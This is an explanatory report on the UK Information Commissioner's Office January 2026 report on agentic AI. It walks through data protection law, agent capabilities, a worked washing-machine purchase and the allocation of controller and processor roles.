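# The UK Information Commissioner's Office report on agentic AI and data protection (January 2026)

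## The regulator, the report and the law it applies

On 8 January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's independent regulator for data protection and freedom of information, published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*. The report is 68 pages long, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*. It covers AI systems that combine a large language model, or a similar model, with tools, memory and data, so that they can plan and carry out tasks with limited human direction. The ICO describes the report as early thinking, not guidance.

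The ICO's main finding is that the design and architecture of an agentic system affect how data protection law applies to it and how people can exercise their rights. Access to data and tools matters most, along with the controls around that access. For example, if a household's grocery agent can only open one supermarket's website and spend up to £80, it handles a shopping list, an address and a card number. If the same model can also access the household's email, bank account and diary, it also handles medical appointments, salaries and letters from people who do not know about the agent, which raises many more legal questions. Compliance with data protection law can therefore be judged only for a particular system with particular connections, not for a model in general. The ICO's examples of poor construction are systems with no clear purpose, systems linked to databases that their tasks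 do not need, and systems that lack any means of securing access or of monitoring and stopping what the agent does.

The ICO's press release for the report, *AI'll get that!* (2026), led with personal shopping "AI-gents" that might arrive within five years and could check a bank balance, wait for the January sales and haggle with the seller. It described agentic commerce as "set to become a mainstay" of busy lives. The report is more cautious. It treats that outcome as a long-term possibility and describes many uses of agents as unproven.

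### One regulator, two names

The ICO's brief is much wider than AI. It oversees the Data Protection Act 2018, the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the Freedom of Information Act 2000 and several other laws. It can audit organisations, take enforcement action and bring criminal prosecutions. Fines under the UK GDPR can reach £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO unveils business guidance as Data Act becomes law*.

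The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA), which amended UK data protection law in stages, gave the regulator two further powers of investigation. According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), it can require an organisation to commission and pay for a report on its own systems, and can compel a person to attend an interview. The factsheet gives encryption as an example of a subject technical enough to need such a report. Agents seem an equally good candidate, though the factsheet does not mention them. The DUAA also made it the regulator's principal objective to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in its use. While pursuing this objective, the regulator must consider the desirability of innovation and competition, among other things. This mix of duties helps explain why the report lists inventions the regulator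 would welcome as well as warnings.

Some documents from late 2026 call the regulator the "Information Commission" because the DUAA changed its legal form. The ICO was a corporation sole, meaning that one office-holder, the Information Commissioner, held all its powers. On 30 September 2026, its functions passed to the Information Commission, whose board makes decisions collectively. The regulator's role, responsibilities and powers stayed the same, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). References to the Information Commissioner in UK law now mean the Commission, which may also continue work that the Commissioner began, as the ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025) explains.

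The regulator has been renamed before. It started in 1984 as the Data Protection Registrar and became the Data Protection Commissioner in 2000 and the ICO in 2001, according to the ICO's *A year in review*. The latest name is not yet used consistently. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, still wrote "ICO" eight days after the change, while DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) used the new name in November. The DUAA also lets the chair of the new body keep the old title of Information Commissioner.

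### The legal vocabulary

The ICO assumes that readers of the report already know a good deal of law. One of its examples can illustrate most of the legal terms. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, a lettings company uses an AI agent to judge whether an applicant would be a reliable tenant.

*Personal data* is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, which the ICO often calls "personal information". The applicant's payslip is personal data, and so is a file with only a reference number if the company can match that number to the applicant. The ICO's *What is personal information* also treats IP addresses and cookie identifiers as possible personal data, and excludes information about companies and dead people.

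According to the business guide *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, *processing* means any type of handling of personal data. The agent processes the payslip when it opens the file, summarises it or passes it to another program. Handling counts as processing even when it is unintentional. Some AI developers argued in 2024 that they handled personal data only incidentally, but the ICO rejected the argument in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). So an agent that comes across a neighbour's complaint while checking the applicant's references is also processing the neighbour's data.

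The *controller* is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* does so on the controller's behalf. The lettings company is a controller because it decided to vet applicants and how to do it. A hosting firm that stores the files on the company's instructions is a processor. Two bodies that make those decisions together are joint controllers. The distinction determines which duties each party has, but the ICO's *A guide to controllers and processors* notes that the regulator can act against both controllers and processors and that individuals can claim compensation from both.

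Every use of personal data needs a *lawful basis*, a ground that the law recognises. The original six are consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. The DUAA added a seventh, recognised legitimate interests, for purposes that the legislation specifies. The lettings company might rely on contract to check the applicant's income, since she has asked for a tenancy and the check is a step towards one. Legitimate interests is the most flexible ground, and an organisation relying on it must meet a three-part test. It must have a legitimate purpose, it must need the data to achieve that purpose, and the person's interests must not outweigh the organisation's.

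As well as requiring a lawful basis, the UK GDPR sets out seven principles that apply to all processing. It took effect in January 2021, after the UK left the European Union, and the DUAA has since amended it.

| Principle | What it demands | In the lettings case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | A lawful basis, no misleading or unduly harmful use, and openness about who uses the data and why | The company tells applicants that an agent will read their documents |
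| Purpose limitation | Specified purposes, and no incompatible reuse | Payslips sent in for a rent check do not go to the marketing team |
| Data minimisation | Data that is adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs | The agent sees three payslips and not the applicant's whole inbox |
| Accuracy | Correct data, and prompt correction of errors | The company corrects a false record of rent arrears |
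| Storage limitation | No keeping of data for longer than the purpose needs | The company deletes bank statements it no longer needs |
| Security | Technical and organisational protection | One applicant cannot coax the agent into showing another's file |
| Accountability | Responsibility for compliance, and evidence of it | The company can show what the agent read, and when |

*Special category data* is data that the law protects more strongly, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. A letter about a disability benefit among the applicant's papers would count, because it reveals information about her health. To use it, the company needs a lawful basis and must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9 of the UK GDPR.

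An organisation must complete a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) before any processing likely to put people at high risk. In its DPIA, the lettings company would write down what its agent can read, how a wrong verdict could deny someone a home, and what it will do to prevent that. The ICO's list of activities that point to high risk includes innovative technology and "invisible" processing, which happens without the knowledge of the people concerned. An agent that searches the web for facts about applicants could involve both.

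The *data protection officer* (DPO) advises an organisation on data protection law and monitors its compliance. Hart District Council's *UK GDPR terminology guide* stresses that the DPO works independently. At the lettings company, the DPO might read the assessment and advise against giving the agent any bank statements.

### Where the report came from

The ICO had promised the report seven months earlier, when it launched its AI and biometrics strategy, *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, on 5 June 2025 (ICO, *People must trust their information is protected in the age of AI*, 2025). Most of the strategy deals with technology already in use: facial recognition by the police, automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and the training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI. It treats agentic AI as an emerging risk, because systems that act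 autonomously raise questions of accountability (who answers for an agent's mistake) and redress (how the person harmed gets it put right).

In *Our plan of action*, part of the same strategy, the ICO said it would first talk to industry, then publish a Tech Futures report examining accountability and redress, and then consult on the problems that emerged. The ICO uses its Tech Futures series to examine at length technologies that raise especially complex, high-risk privacy questions. John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, announced the coming report at an event in Parliament that month. In the speech, as published by the ICO, he compared generative AI, which might write a shopping list, with an agent, which might enter an online shop and use a person's ID and payment details to place the order.

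The ICO was looking some way ahead of ordinary practice. In 2024, only 8% of UK organisations reported using AI decision-making tools when processing personal information, a figure cited in the strategy. Of the two promised themes, accountability is more prominent, with its own heading in the report's chapter on risks. Redress has no heading of its own and is covered mainly through people's rights to contest automated decisions and to correct their data.

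Much of the report's legal analysis predates it. In January 2024 the ICO opened a five-part consultation on generative AI, which drew responses from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public. It published its conclusions on 12 December 2024, along with a blog post, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), in which it criticised a serious lack of transparency in the industry. The ICO kept its original positions on purpose limitation, accuracy, and the allocation of controllership between model developers and deployers. It revised its positions on the lawful basis for web scraping and on individual rights. Legitimate interests remained the only realistic lawful basis for training a model on personal data scraped from the web, but developers would now have to show why other ways of collecting data were unsuitable. Controllers would have to design systems so that people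 can exercise their rights over their data, and developers who say they cannot identify people in the data must demonstrate this.

The same response rejected the arguments that data protection law has an "AI exemption" and that a practice meets people's reasonable expectations merely because it has become common in the industry. Both arguments are likely to be made again about agents.

The 2026 report refers readers to these conclusions, notably on purpose limitation and on the false statements that language models produce. However, the consultation dealt with models that generate text and images, and a large part of it concerned how developers train them. It did not set out to cover systems that open accounts and spend money. The ICO also warned in 2024 that the data reform then before Parliament, which became the DUAA, might affect its positions. The older analysis is therefore a starting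 point for agents, and parts of it may need revision.

### Method and scope

The ICO drew on desk research, interviews and "futures methodologies", which its *Annex I* describes. The first of these methodologies was Futurecast, a role-play the ICO adapted from UN Global Pulse, a United Nations innovation initiative. At two internal workshops, participants played parties that agentic AI would affect or that could shape it, and responded to events along an imagined timeline. They sorted their observations into political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental factors. The organisers repeated the exercise with different people to identify recurring themes, which were control, transparency and economic effects.

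The ICO then interviewed academics, interest groups and industry. It asked about the state of the technology, best and worst outcomes, information rights, means of control and the shape of the market. Its staff drew up a long list of uncertainties, cut it to three and then chose two: how capable agents will be and how widely they will be adopted. They combined these two to produce the report's four scenarios for the next two to five years.

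This is a reasonable way to find out which questions a regulator should ask, but it provides thin evidence of what agents can do or how often they go wrong. The annex does not give the number of interviews, name any interviewee or describe any test of an agent. Readers therefore cannot judge how much weight to give the many statements that the report attributes to "some stakeholders". Several footnotes on current products cite the makers' own announcements, and the latest dated ones are from November 2025. The legal parts depend far less on this evidence because they apply existing duties.

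The ICO also excludes four kinds of harm from the report's scope: the economic impact of job losses, environmental impacts, impacts on competition, and "collective disempowerment". It does not explain the last phrase, which usually refers to people losing influence over the institutions that govern their lives as machines make more of the decisions. It also leaves out artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical systems that match or exceed human ability across all tasks, and any associated existential risks. In the ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, even the two scenarios with highly capable agents stop short of artificial general intelligence.

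These limits follow from the ICO's remit as a data protection regulator, and it has committed to keep working with others where data protection overlaps with the excluded subjects. Competition is the hardest of these to exclude, because a supplier's size affects how much personal data it holds. In the scenario where capable agents are everywhere, the ICO expects dominant suppliers to emerge and perhaps raise competition issues.

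Within those limits the executive summary names eight risks as "novel". The word is generous, since the chapter on risks allows that agents may in some cases only aggravate problems that other AI systems already pose. The eight are:

- uncertainty over who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain;
- rapid automation of complex tasks, and with it more automated decision-making (decisions about people with no meaningful human involvement);
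- purposes so broad that they can accommodate open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents;
- processing of personal data beyond what the task needs;
- unintended use or inference of special category data;
- complexity that reduces transparency and makes it harder for people to exercise their rights;
- new threats to cyber security that arise from the nature of agentic AI;
- concentration of personal data to serve personal assistants.

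## What the report means by an AI agent and what it expects agents to do

The eight risks arise because an agent can do more with personal data than a chatbot can. The ICO's definition starts with a foundation model, usually a large language model (LLM), which developers train on vast amounts of language. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. The ICO defines agentic AI as the capability that results when developers "scaffold" the model by connecting it to databases, a memory, a computer's operating system and ways of acting on the world. An agentic system is any computing system that uses this capability.

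How agentic a system is depends on what its developers connect to the model. A model on its own can draft a letter to a landlord, and with access to an email account it can also send the letter, read the reply and book a visit.

The word "agent" is much older than LLMs, and in computing it covers any software that carries out tasks with some degree of automation. Earlier agents followed a fixed method within preset limits. Agents built on LLMs take instructions in ordinary language, work out their own plan and change it when circumstances change. They also have the faults of the models they are built on, including invented facts, confident mistakes and bias from the training data. These faults matter more when the system can act on them. For example, an agent that invents a delivery date might cancel the user's other appointments for that day, while a chatbot would only give the user the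 wrong date.

The ICO assumes that people and organisations will often treat an agent's output as reasoned and rely on it, but it takes no position on whether LLMs reason.

A paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of the ICO and three other UK regulators, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of users. The ICO's definition is broader in one respect, because it also covers agents that run in the background of other software without instructions from an individual user. It also suits data protection better, because each component it lists is a place where personal data can enter, stay or leave.

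### Four capabilities and five measures

The ICO expects agentic systems to show four capabilities, each to some extent. An agent that books a work trip to Leeds could use all of them:

- *Perception* is the ability to handle many kinds of input, including material that nobody designed for machines. The agent reads a colleague's rambling email to find the date of the meeting.
- *Planning* covers dividing a task into smaller ones and checking for errors. The agent splits the trip into a train, a hotel and a taxi, and notices that the first train it found arrives too late.
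- *Action* means using tools, dealing with people or other agents, and writing and running code. The agent buys the ticket.
- *Learning and memory* let the agent adapt to feedback and to its user's preferences. It records that the traveller wants a ground-floor room, and it may keep that detail long after the trip.

The ICO also lists five measures that researchers have begun to use to compare agents.

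| Measure | What it captures | A low example | A high example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How little human input the system needs | Asks before every step | Works overnight without supervision |
| Efficacy | How far it can interact with the world and affect it | Drafts an email | Sends the email and transfers money |
| Goal complexity | How complicated and long-term its goals can be | Books one meeting | Organises a conference over six months |
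| Generality | How many roles, contexts and kinds of task it can handle | Handles refund requests only | Handles a household's travel, bills and shopping |
| Underspecification | How far it can reach a goal without instructions on the method | Follows a list of steps | Receives only the words "sort out my house move" |

A system can score high on one measure and low on another. A research agent that reads public web pages all night has a lot of autonomy but little efficacy. A payment agent that asks permission for each transfer has little autonomy but high efficacy, because one mistaken approval could empty an account. The ICO sets no thresholds for these measures, so they help describe an agent but do not determine whether a system is one.

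### Three cases at the boundary

The report covers systems that, despite their limits, can pursue goals autonomously, adapt to new situations and show some capacity resembling reasoning. It excludes systems that do one narrow task and cannot learn or carry out new approaches.

A chatbot without tools is outside the report's scope, even if its seller calls it an agent. The ICO had already noticed sellers doing this, and the practice was still common ten months later, when *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) described a test for telling the two apart. Suppliers also defined agents differently. The marketing software company Klaviyo included human sign-off in its definition, while Amazon's guide left it out.

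GOV.UK Chat, the government's assistant for questions about public services, is best classed as a chatbot with one tool, just short of an agent in the report's sense. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it looks up relevant pages and then has an LLM write an answer from them. It therefore combines a model with a database, as the ICO's definition requires. But it only answers questions. It cannot fill in a form or change a record, and it does not pursue a goal over several steps.

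Suppose a shop's software orders 40 boxes of detergent whenever fewer than ten remain. It spends money with no human involved, but it falls outside the report's scope because it cannot plan or adapt. The ICO gives automatic stock ordering as an example of the older kind of agent. If the shop replaced the fixed rule with an LLM that read suppliers' emails, compared prices and chose a new supplier during a shortage, the system would be within scope.

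A coding agent clearly fits the ICO's definition of an AI agent. When given a bug report, it reads the program, identifies a likely cause, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The ICO gives writing and running code as an example of action. A coding agent may handle very little personal data, or a lot if the test database contains real customers' records.

The UK GDPR applies to a stock-ordering program or a simple chatbot that processes personal data, just as it applies to an agent.

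### The uses the ICO reviewed

The ICO often writes that agents "could" do something without saying when, so the timing of some uses is unclear. The table sorts the uses by the timing the ICO gave in January 2026.

| Area | Already in use | Near term | Later, or with no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reports and summaries from sources the agent can open | – | – |
| Coding | Writing scripts and checking programmers' work in real time | – | – |
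| Planning and booking | Basic tasks, such as finding a meeting time or searching for travel | Managing a diary proactively, booking social activities | Dealing directly with other parties' agents |
| Shopping | Suggesting retailers and products that fit a budget | Paying and arranging delivery, with permission | Buying without a specific prompt, negotiating prices |
| Customer service | Data entry, checking a complaint against several systems | – | Refunds, forms, appointments, highly personalised promotions |
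| Recruitment | – | – | Writing job descriptions, filtering applicants, first interviews, feedback |
| Insurance | – | – | Reviewing claims, flagging possible fraud, making recommendations |
| Government services | – | Experiments with employment guidance | Updating records after a house move |
| Cybersecurity | Early cases of attackers using agents | Helping human attackers do more | Large attacks with little human involvement, automated defence |
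| Medicine and care | – | – | Teams of agents that support diagnosis, treatment plans and carers |
| Personal assistants | – | – | One agent that works across a person's devices and services |

Recruitment and insurance are the least certain entries. The ICO gives no date for them, but some of these functions were probably already on sale, because its footnotes cite articles from Salesforce and Simplifai, which sell software for this kind of work. For shopping, it cites OpenAI's announcement of purchases inside ChatGPT, which suggests that payment was closer than "near term" implies. The entry on cyber attacks has firmer support, because Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that an attacker had used its model's agentic capabilities in an espionage campaign.

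The people the ICO interviewed disagreed about how far agents would spread. Some thought agents would be able to do "anything". Others expected slower adoption in law, finance and medicine, where an error could make an organisation liable. The most ambitious idea for offices was a "digital twin" of a person's job, and the ICO had already seen early versions.

Several technical developments could widen the range of uses. Most interviewees expected progress on multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a job or negotiate with one another. They also expected agents to accept speech, images and touch, and to appear in cars, household devices and eventually robots. The ICO describes "large action models", which would produce physical movements much as LLMs produce text. It also describes small models trained on specialised material, some of which could run on a person's own device.

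Interviewees also suggested that progress in LLMs might slow or stop in the short to medium term. By September 2026, there was evidence against this. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that leading models could increasingly complete long, complex tasks with little human involvement once someone had set the task. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

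### A worked example: buying a washing machine

The ICO's most detailed example, which its press release also uses, is a shopping agent that makes a large purchase and may research the market and look for finance. The ICO does not specify the item, but using a washing machine as an example makes the flows of data easier to follow.

Suppose Maya's washing machine breaks down. She tells her personal agent to buy a new one for no more than £500 and to have it delivered when she is at home. The agent checks her bank account and sees that she has £520 to last until payday. Her calendar shows a clinic appointment on Tuesday and nothing on Thursday. The agent compares machines and picks one at £479. It then contacts the retailer's agent, which agrees to £449 with delivery on Thursday.

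The agent pays, leaving £71 in the account. A car insurance bill of £120 is due before payday, so the agent asks a lender for terms and proposes a £100 loan. In the ICO's example, the shopper must agree to any finance, so the agent waits for Maya's answer.

| Step | Personal data involved | Who passes it to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Maya's request, address and spending limit | Maya to the agent's provider, which may pass it to a separate company that runs the model |
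| Budget check | Balance and coming bills, perhaps every recent transaction | Bank to the agent's provider |
| Calendar check | Free days, perhaps the clinic appointment and other people's names | Calendar provider to the agent's provider |
| Product search | Postcode and the features she wants | Agent's provider to search services and retailers |
| Negotiation | Offers, delivery day, perhaps membership of a loyalty scheme | Agent's provider to the retailer and the supplier of its agent, and back |
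| Payment | Card details or a code that stands in for them, amount, retailer | Agent's provider to a payment company, which contacts the bank and the retailer |
| Delivery | Name, address, telephone number, delivery day | Retailer to a delivery company |
| Loan proposal | Income, spending, amount of the loan | Agent's provider to a lender, which may consult a credit reference agency |
| Memory | The purchase, the price paid and any preferences learned | Stays with the agent's provider |

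The purchase can involve twelve parties: Maya, the agent's provider, the company that runs the model, the bank, the calendar provider, a search service, the retailer, the supplier of the retailer's agent, the payment company, the delivery company, the lender and the credit reference agency. One business may fill several of these roles. For example, a large technology company could supply the agent, the model, the calendar and the search service, and so hold most of the data. The ICO's version of the purchase could add another party because it allows for a separate financial agent that checks the budget and then adjusts the buyer's other spending plans.

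The data also includes information about people who have no part in the sale. Maya's calendar may contain a friend's name, and her bank statement may show a payment to her sister.

### Shopping and booking agents by late 2026

Many of the parts that Maya's agent needs existed by the end of 2026, but agents that buy on their own were still unusual.

Companies moved fastest on technical standards. Without a shared standard, every retailer would have to build a separate connection for every agent. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* reports that in September 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, for buying within a chat, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it developed with the payments company Stripe. Shopify and Google then developed the Universal Commerce Protocol, which EY describes as an open standard that gives agents a shared language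 for commerce.

Forrester's *Agentic Commerce’s Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust* describes OpenAI's protocol as a way to shorten the path from finding a product to paying for it. Google's protocol also lets an agent show discounts at checkout, and it came with business agents that act like digital sales staff. These could represent the retailer in Maya's negotiation.

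Visa has a platform that lets agents pay on a user's behalf. Retail Systems' *ICO says personal shopping ‘AI-gents’ could arrive in next 5 years* gives Visa's example of an agent that buys tickets once the price falls below a set level. The user gives the instruction once, and the agent may buy the tickets days later without another prompt. This is close to the proactive buying that the ICO considered a long-term possibility, although the user still chooses the item and the price limit.

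Standards can exist without many people using them. McKinsey's *Europe's agentic commerce moment* reports that AI already influences what European shoppers choose, but that purchases by AI are still to come. Shoppers trust AI most when it supports their own judgement. Consultancies such as EY, Forrester and McKinsey sell advice on this market and have some interest in its growth, which makes McKinsey's caution about purchases more credible. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers, reached a similar view in August. Agents had begun to pay autonomously, but only "at the margins", and nobody knew how quickly the volume would grow. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining agentic AI*, found the same limit that month in advertising, where agents can plan campaigns and negotiate for space but still stopped before any money moved.

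Many retailers use software that blocks automated visitors, which is a practical obstacle for AI agents that shop. *Amazon opens its search to outside stores as bots block AI shoppers* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that such software turned away an AI agent at 29 of 200 retailers, or about one in seven. The same article reported that AI Mode, part of Google's search service, had begun to book plumbers.

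Amazon had gone further and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, Comet. In September 2026 a US appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won. According to Rijo (2026), in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim*, the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. The ruling concerns a hacking claim under US law and does not settle who is responsible for the personal data under the UK GDPR.

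A retailer may not know that it is dealing with an agent. Loosemore says that some agents identify themselves with a digital signature, while others work inside the customer's own browser and look like the customer. He recommends that a business check who runs the agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. He also recommends limiting the action itself with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation for anything unusual, and a receipt. Unlike an identity check, these limits still work when an agent does not identify itself. In Maya's case, the retailer could ask her to confirm the £449 payment whether or not it had recognised her agent.

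The ICO returned to the subject in *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising published on 13 November 2026. Its chapter on emerging uses divides AI in retail into conversational services that retailers run, product discovery through general-purpose AI services, and agents that act for consumers. The distinction matters for Maya because a retailer's assistant works for the retailer even when it is helping her. The ICO describes organisations as "using or exploring" the technology and finds no new set of data protection requirements for online advertising.

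*Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that on 16 November the UK's four main digital regulators published an open letter about personal agents such as Meta's Muse. The regulators asked companies that had launched such agents, or soon would, to talk to them "early and openly".

### The government's own agents

The ICO reported that the UK government was exploring the use of agents in some public services by 2027. The government's original announcement, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* (August 2025), set out a slower and more conditional timetable. AI companies and civil servants would spend six to twelve months building a prototype. If it passed an evaluation at every stage, a national launch could follow from late 2027. Using it would be optional.

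The plan started with employment support, helping people choose careers, training and apprenticeships. It would move on to "life admin" only if the employment support worked. After a house move, for example, an agent might change the address on a digital driving licence, register the person with a new GP and update the electoral register.

The government chose Anthropic to help build and pilot the employment assistant. The company describes it as an agentic system that gives job seekers individual advice, directs them to services and remembers earlier conversations. Users will be able to control what it remembers and opt out at any time. techUK (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reported in January that a pilot was due to begin later that year.

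GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions but does not act, is much further along. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. The accuracy of Chat's answers rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Users tried 508 times to trick it into giving harmful or inappropriate answers, and its safeguards stopped every attempt. By August, the Government Digital Service's page *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) listed Chat as part of the app.

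These results are weak evidence of how well an agent would perform. Chat draws only on published guidance, and some users in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which the service did not offer. An agent that registers someone with a GP would need that information and permission to use it, and its mistakes would change official records. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service still described its work on agents that complete tasks for users as experiments.

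A separate employment project is more cautious. On 20 November 2026 the government's AI engineers agreed a 12-month partnership with the Liverpool City Region to help people aged 16 to 24 into work or training. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026), the project starts in January 2027, and the partners will complete data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments before they use any personal information. The tools may combine records from several public services to identify young people who need help, but trained advisers will make every decision about their support.

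The government has said less about private agents that use public services for their owners. Someone could already ask a commercial agent to fill in a benefits form, even if the state never offers its own agent. Loosemore wrote in November 2026 that he knew of no published government position on this. He argues that public services need separate rules from shopping because they are universal and their decisions can have serious consequences; a mistaken benefits claim is harder to put right than an unwanted purchase.

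## Who is responsible for an agent's use of personal data

Maya's purchase can involve twelve parties, and software makes many of the choices that connect them. If her bank details reach the wrong company, each party could blame another, or they could all blame the agent. The ICO rules out blaming the agent. Its argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is not a legal entity, and nobody should treat it as one, even if organisations try to blame it for errors.
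2. The organisations that develop an agent, and those that deploy it (put it to use), do not fully control its behaviour.
3. They do control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.
4. Responsibility for the personal data therefore stays with organisations.

The ICO accepts that agents can surprise the businesses that run them, but it holds those businesses responsible because they chose to use an agent. For example, a retailer may not know what discount its sales agent will offer a customer, but it chose to let software bargain with customers and read their records. This responsibility covers agents that organisations develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. The report presents early thinking, but this part mostly restates existing law, which has no exception for unpredictable software.

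The ICO also predicts that agents will not be conscious or have intent within two to five years, though it cites no research for this. The legal conclusion does not depend on the prediction, because legal personality does not depend on consciousness and UK law gives none to software. A limited company is a legal person, able to own property and pay fines, without being conscious. Dogs are probably conscious, but they cannot be controllers. An agent with intent would not be a controller either, even though controllers decide the purpose of processing, because only a person or body can be one. Consciousness would matter more to the ICO's claim that agents *should not* be legal entities, because it might give Parliament a reason to reconsider their status.

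The Spanish and Dutch data protection authorities agree with the ICO that responsibility stays with organisations. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents on 18 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, the AEPD's position is that the processing remains attributable to the controller or processor that deploys the agent and determines its purposes and essential means. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority took the same view of deployers that month. Neither authority's view binds the UK, but the UK GDPR derives from the EU regulation that both apply.

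Earlier enforcement also supports the ICO's position. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites action by the French, UK, Italian and Greek authorities, which held Clearview AI responsible for the automated collection of more than three billion facial images from the web. The paper also cites Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, but the ban is weaker support because it rested partly on other grounds, such as the lack of a legal basis for training. In both cases one company had built and run the system, so neither shows how to divide responsibility among several companies.

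### The test for each role

A company's role depends on what it does with particular data, so it can have different roles at different points in one sale. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation paper from August 2024, explains that roles depend on who has real influence over why the data is processed (the purposes) and how (the means). A contract can record these roles, but if it conflicts with the facts, the facts determine them.

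A controller makes the "overarching" decisions, such as which categories of data to use, where to get them and what to use them for. A processor follows the controller's documented instructions, though it can decide operational details such as hardware and security arrangements. Joint controllers must agree who does what, but they need not share responsibility equally.

In one of the ICO's examples, a company runs an AI search service and hires a consultancy to analyse the mood of users' queries. If the company gives the consultancy specific instructions and keeps control of the main decisions, the consultancy is a processor. If the instructions are high-level and the consultancy uses a lot of its own judgement, it could be a joint controller.

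People usually give agents high-level instructions. If a retailer tells the supplier of its sales agent only to "sell more washing machines", the supplier's design may determine which customer records the agent reads. That would make the supplier look more like a joint controller. But the ICO's example concerns a consultancy's judgement, and a supplier could argue that choices made by software are different.

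The role of model developers is more contentious. Many offer "closed-access" models, which customers can use but cannot inspect or fundamentally change. The ICO thinks these developers are more likely to be joint controllers than processors when a customer uses the model, because their choices of training data, model design and safeguards partly determine how the model will handle data.

The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* kept this position in December 2024 after receiving 16 responses. Five of the seven survey respondents agreed with the ICO's analysis, but the technology sector mostly argued that developers have too little influence over how customers use their products to be controllers. An industry body warned that a dominant company could push its duties onto a weaker partner, and that joint arrangements could delay replies to people who ask for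 their data. One technology company preferred clear contracts. The concern about bargaining power is reasonable, since a small retailer cannot dictate terms to a large developer. But a dominant developer could also use its power to write a contract that calls it a processor.

The ICO says that a developer using a customer's data for its own purposes, such as improving its own models, is a controller for that use. It firmly rejected the argument from some industry respondents that the developer could remain a processor because the customer would benefit too.

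### The chain behind the washing machine

The 2026 report names uncertainty about these roles as a risk but does not work through a supply chain. The retailer's side of Maya's purchase can serve as an example. Suppose a developer provides a closed-access model, an agent builder turns it into a sales agent, and a tool provider checks delivery addresses. The retailer uses the agent to negotiate with Maya's. The ICO's 2024 test suggests these roles:

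| Party | What it decides | Likely role | What could change the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Why to use an agent, what it may offer, which customer records it may read | Controller | Another party may share control, but the retailer keeps its own duties |
| Agent builder | How the agent stores offers and calls on tools | Processor, if the retailer controls the main decisions | Vague instructions could make it a joint controller; using Maya's offers to improve its product would make it a controller for that use |
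| Model developer | Training data, model design, safeguards | Controller for training on personal data; probably joint controller for the negotiation | It may have no role in the negotiation if the builder runs an openly available model on its own computers |
| Tool provider | How to run the address check | Processor, if it only checks the address and returns a result | Keeping the address for its own database would make it a controller for that use |
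| Maya | What to buy and how much to spend | The person the data is about | She could be a controller for other people's data if she were buying for a business |

Suppose the agent sends Maya's telephone number along with her address, and the tool provider adds the number to a marketing list. The retailer is responsible for the disclosure, because an address check does not need a telephone number. The tool provider is responsible for the marketing, because it chose that purpose itself.

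Responsibility may be harder to assign in real chains of companies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists identifying a controller among the practical questions that arise when several agents and services handle the same data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes from the Spanish guidance that a provider deploying an agent for a business client should document whether it is a controller, a processor or a joint controller. The ICO also wants companies to document their roles. If the retailer and its suppliers do this before the first sale, Maya is less likely to be sent from one company to another when she complains.

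### A consumer's own agent

The UK GDPR does not apply when an individual processes personal data in the course of a purely personal or household activity. Without this exemption, anyone with an address book could have a controller's duties. The ICO's chapter on risks discusses personal assistants but does not mention the exemption.

Buying a washing machine for her own home is a household activity, which is exempt from the UK GDPR, so Maya does not have to send a privacy notice to the friend in her calendar or the sister in her bank records. The exemption does not cover the company that provides her agent. According to a recital to the UK GDPR, which helps to interpret the law, the rules still apply to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing.

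Under the ICO's test, the provider would probably be a controller for much of the processing if it chooses the model, the tools, the default settings and how long the agent keeps information, while Maya only asks for a washing machine under £500. Those choices would make it difficult for the provider to argue that it is only a processor acting on her instructions.

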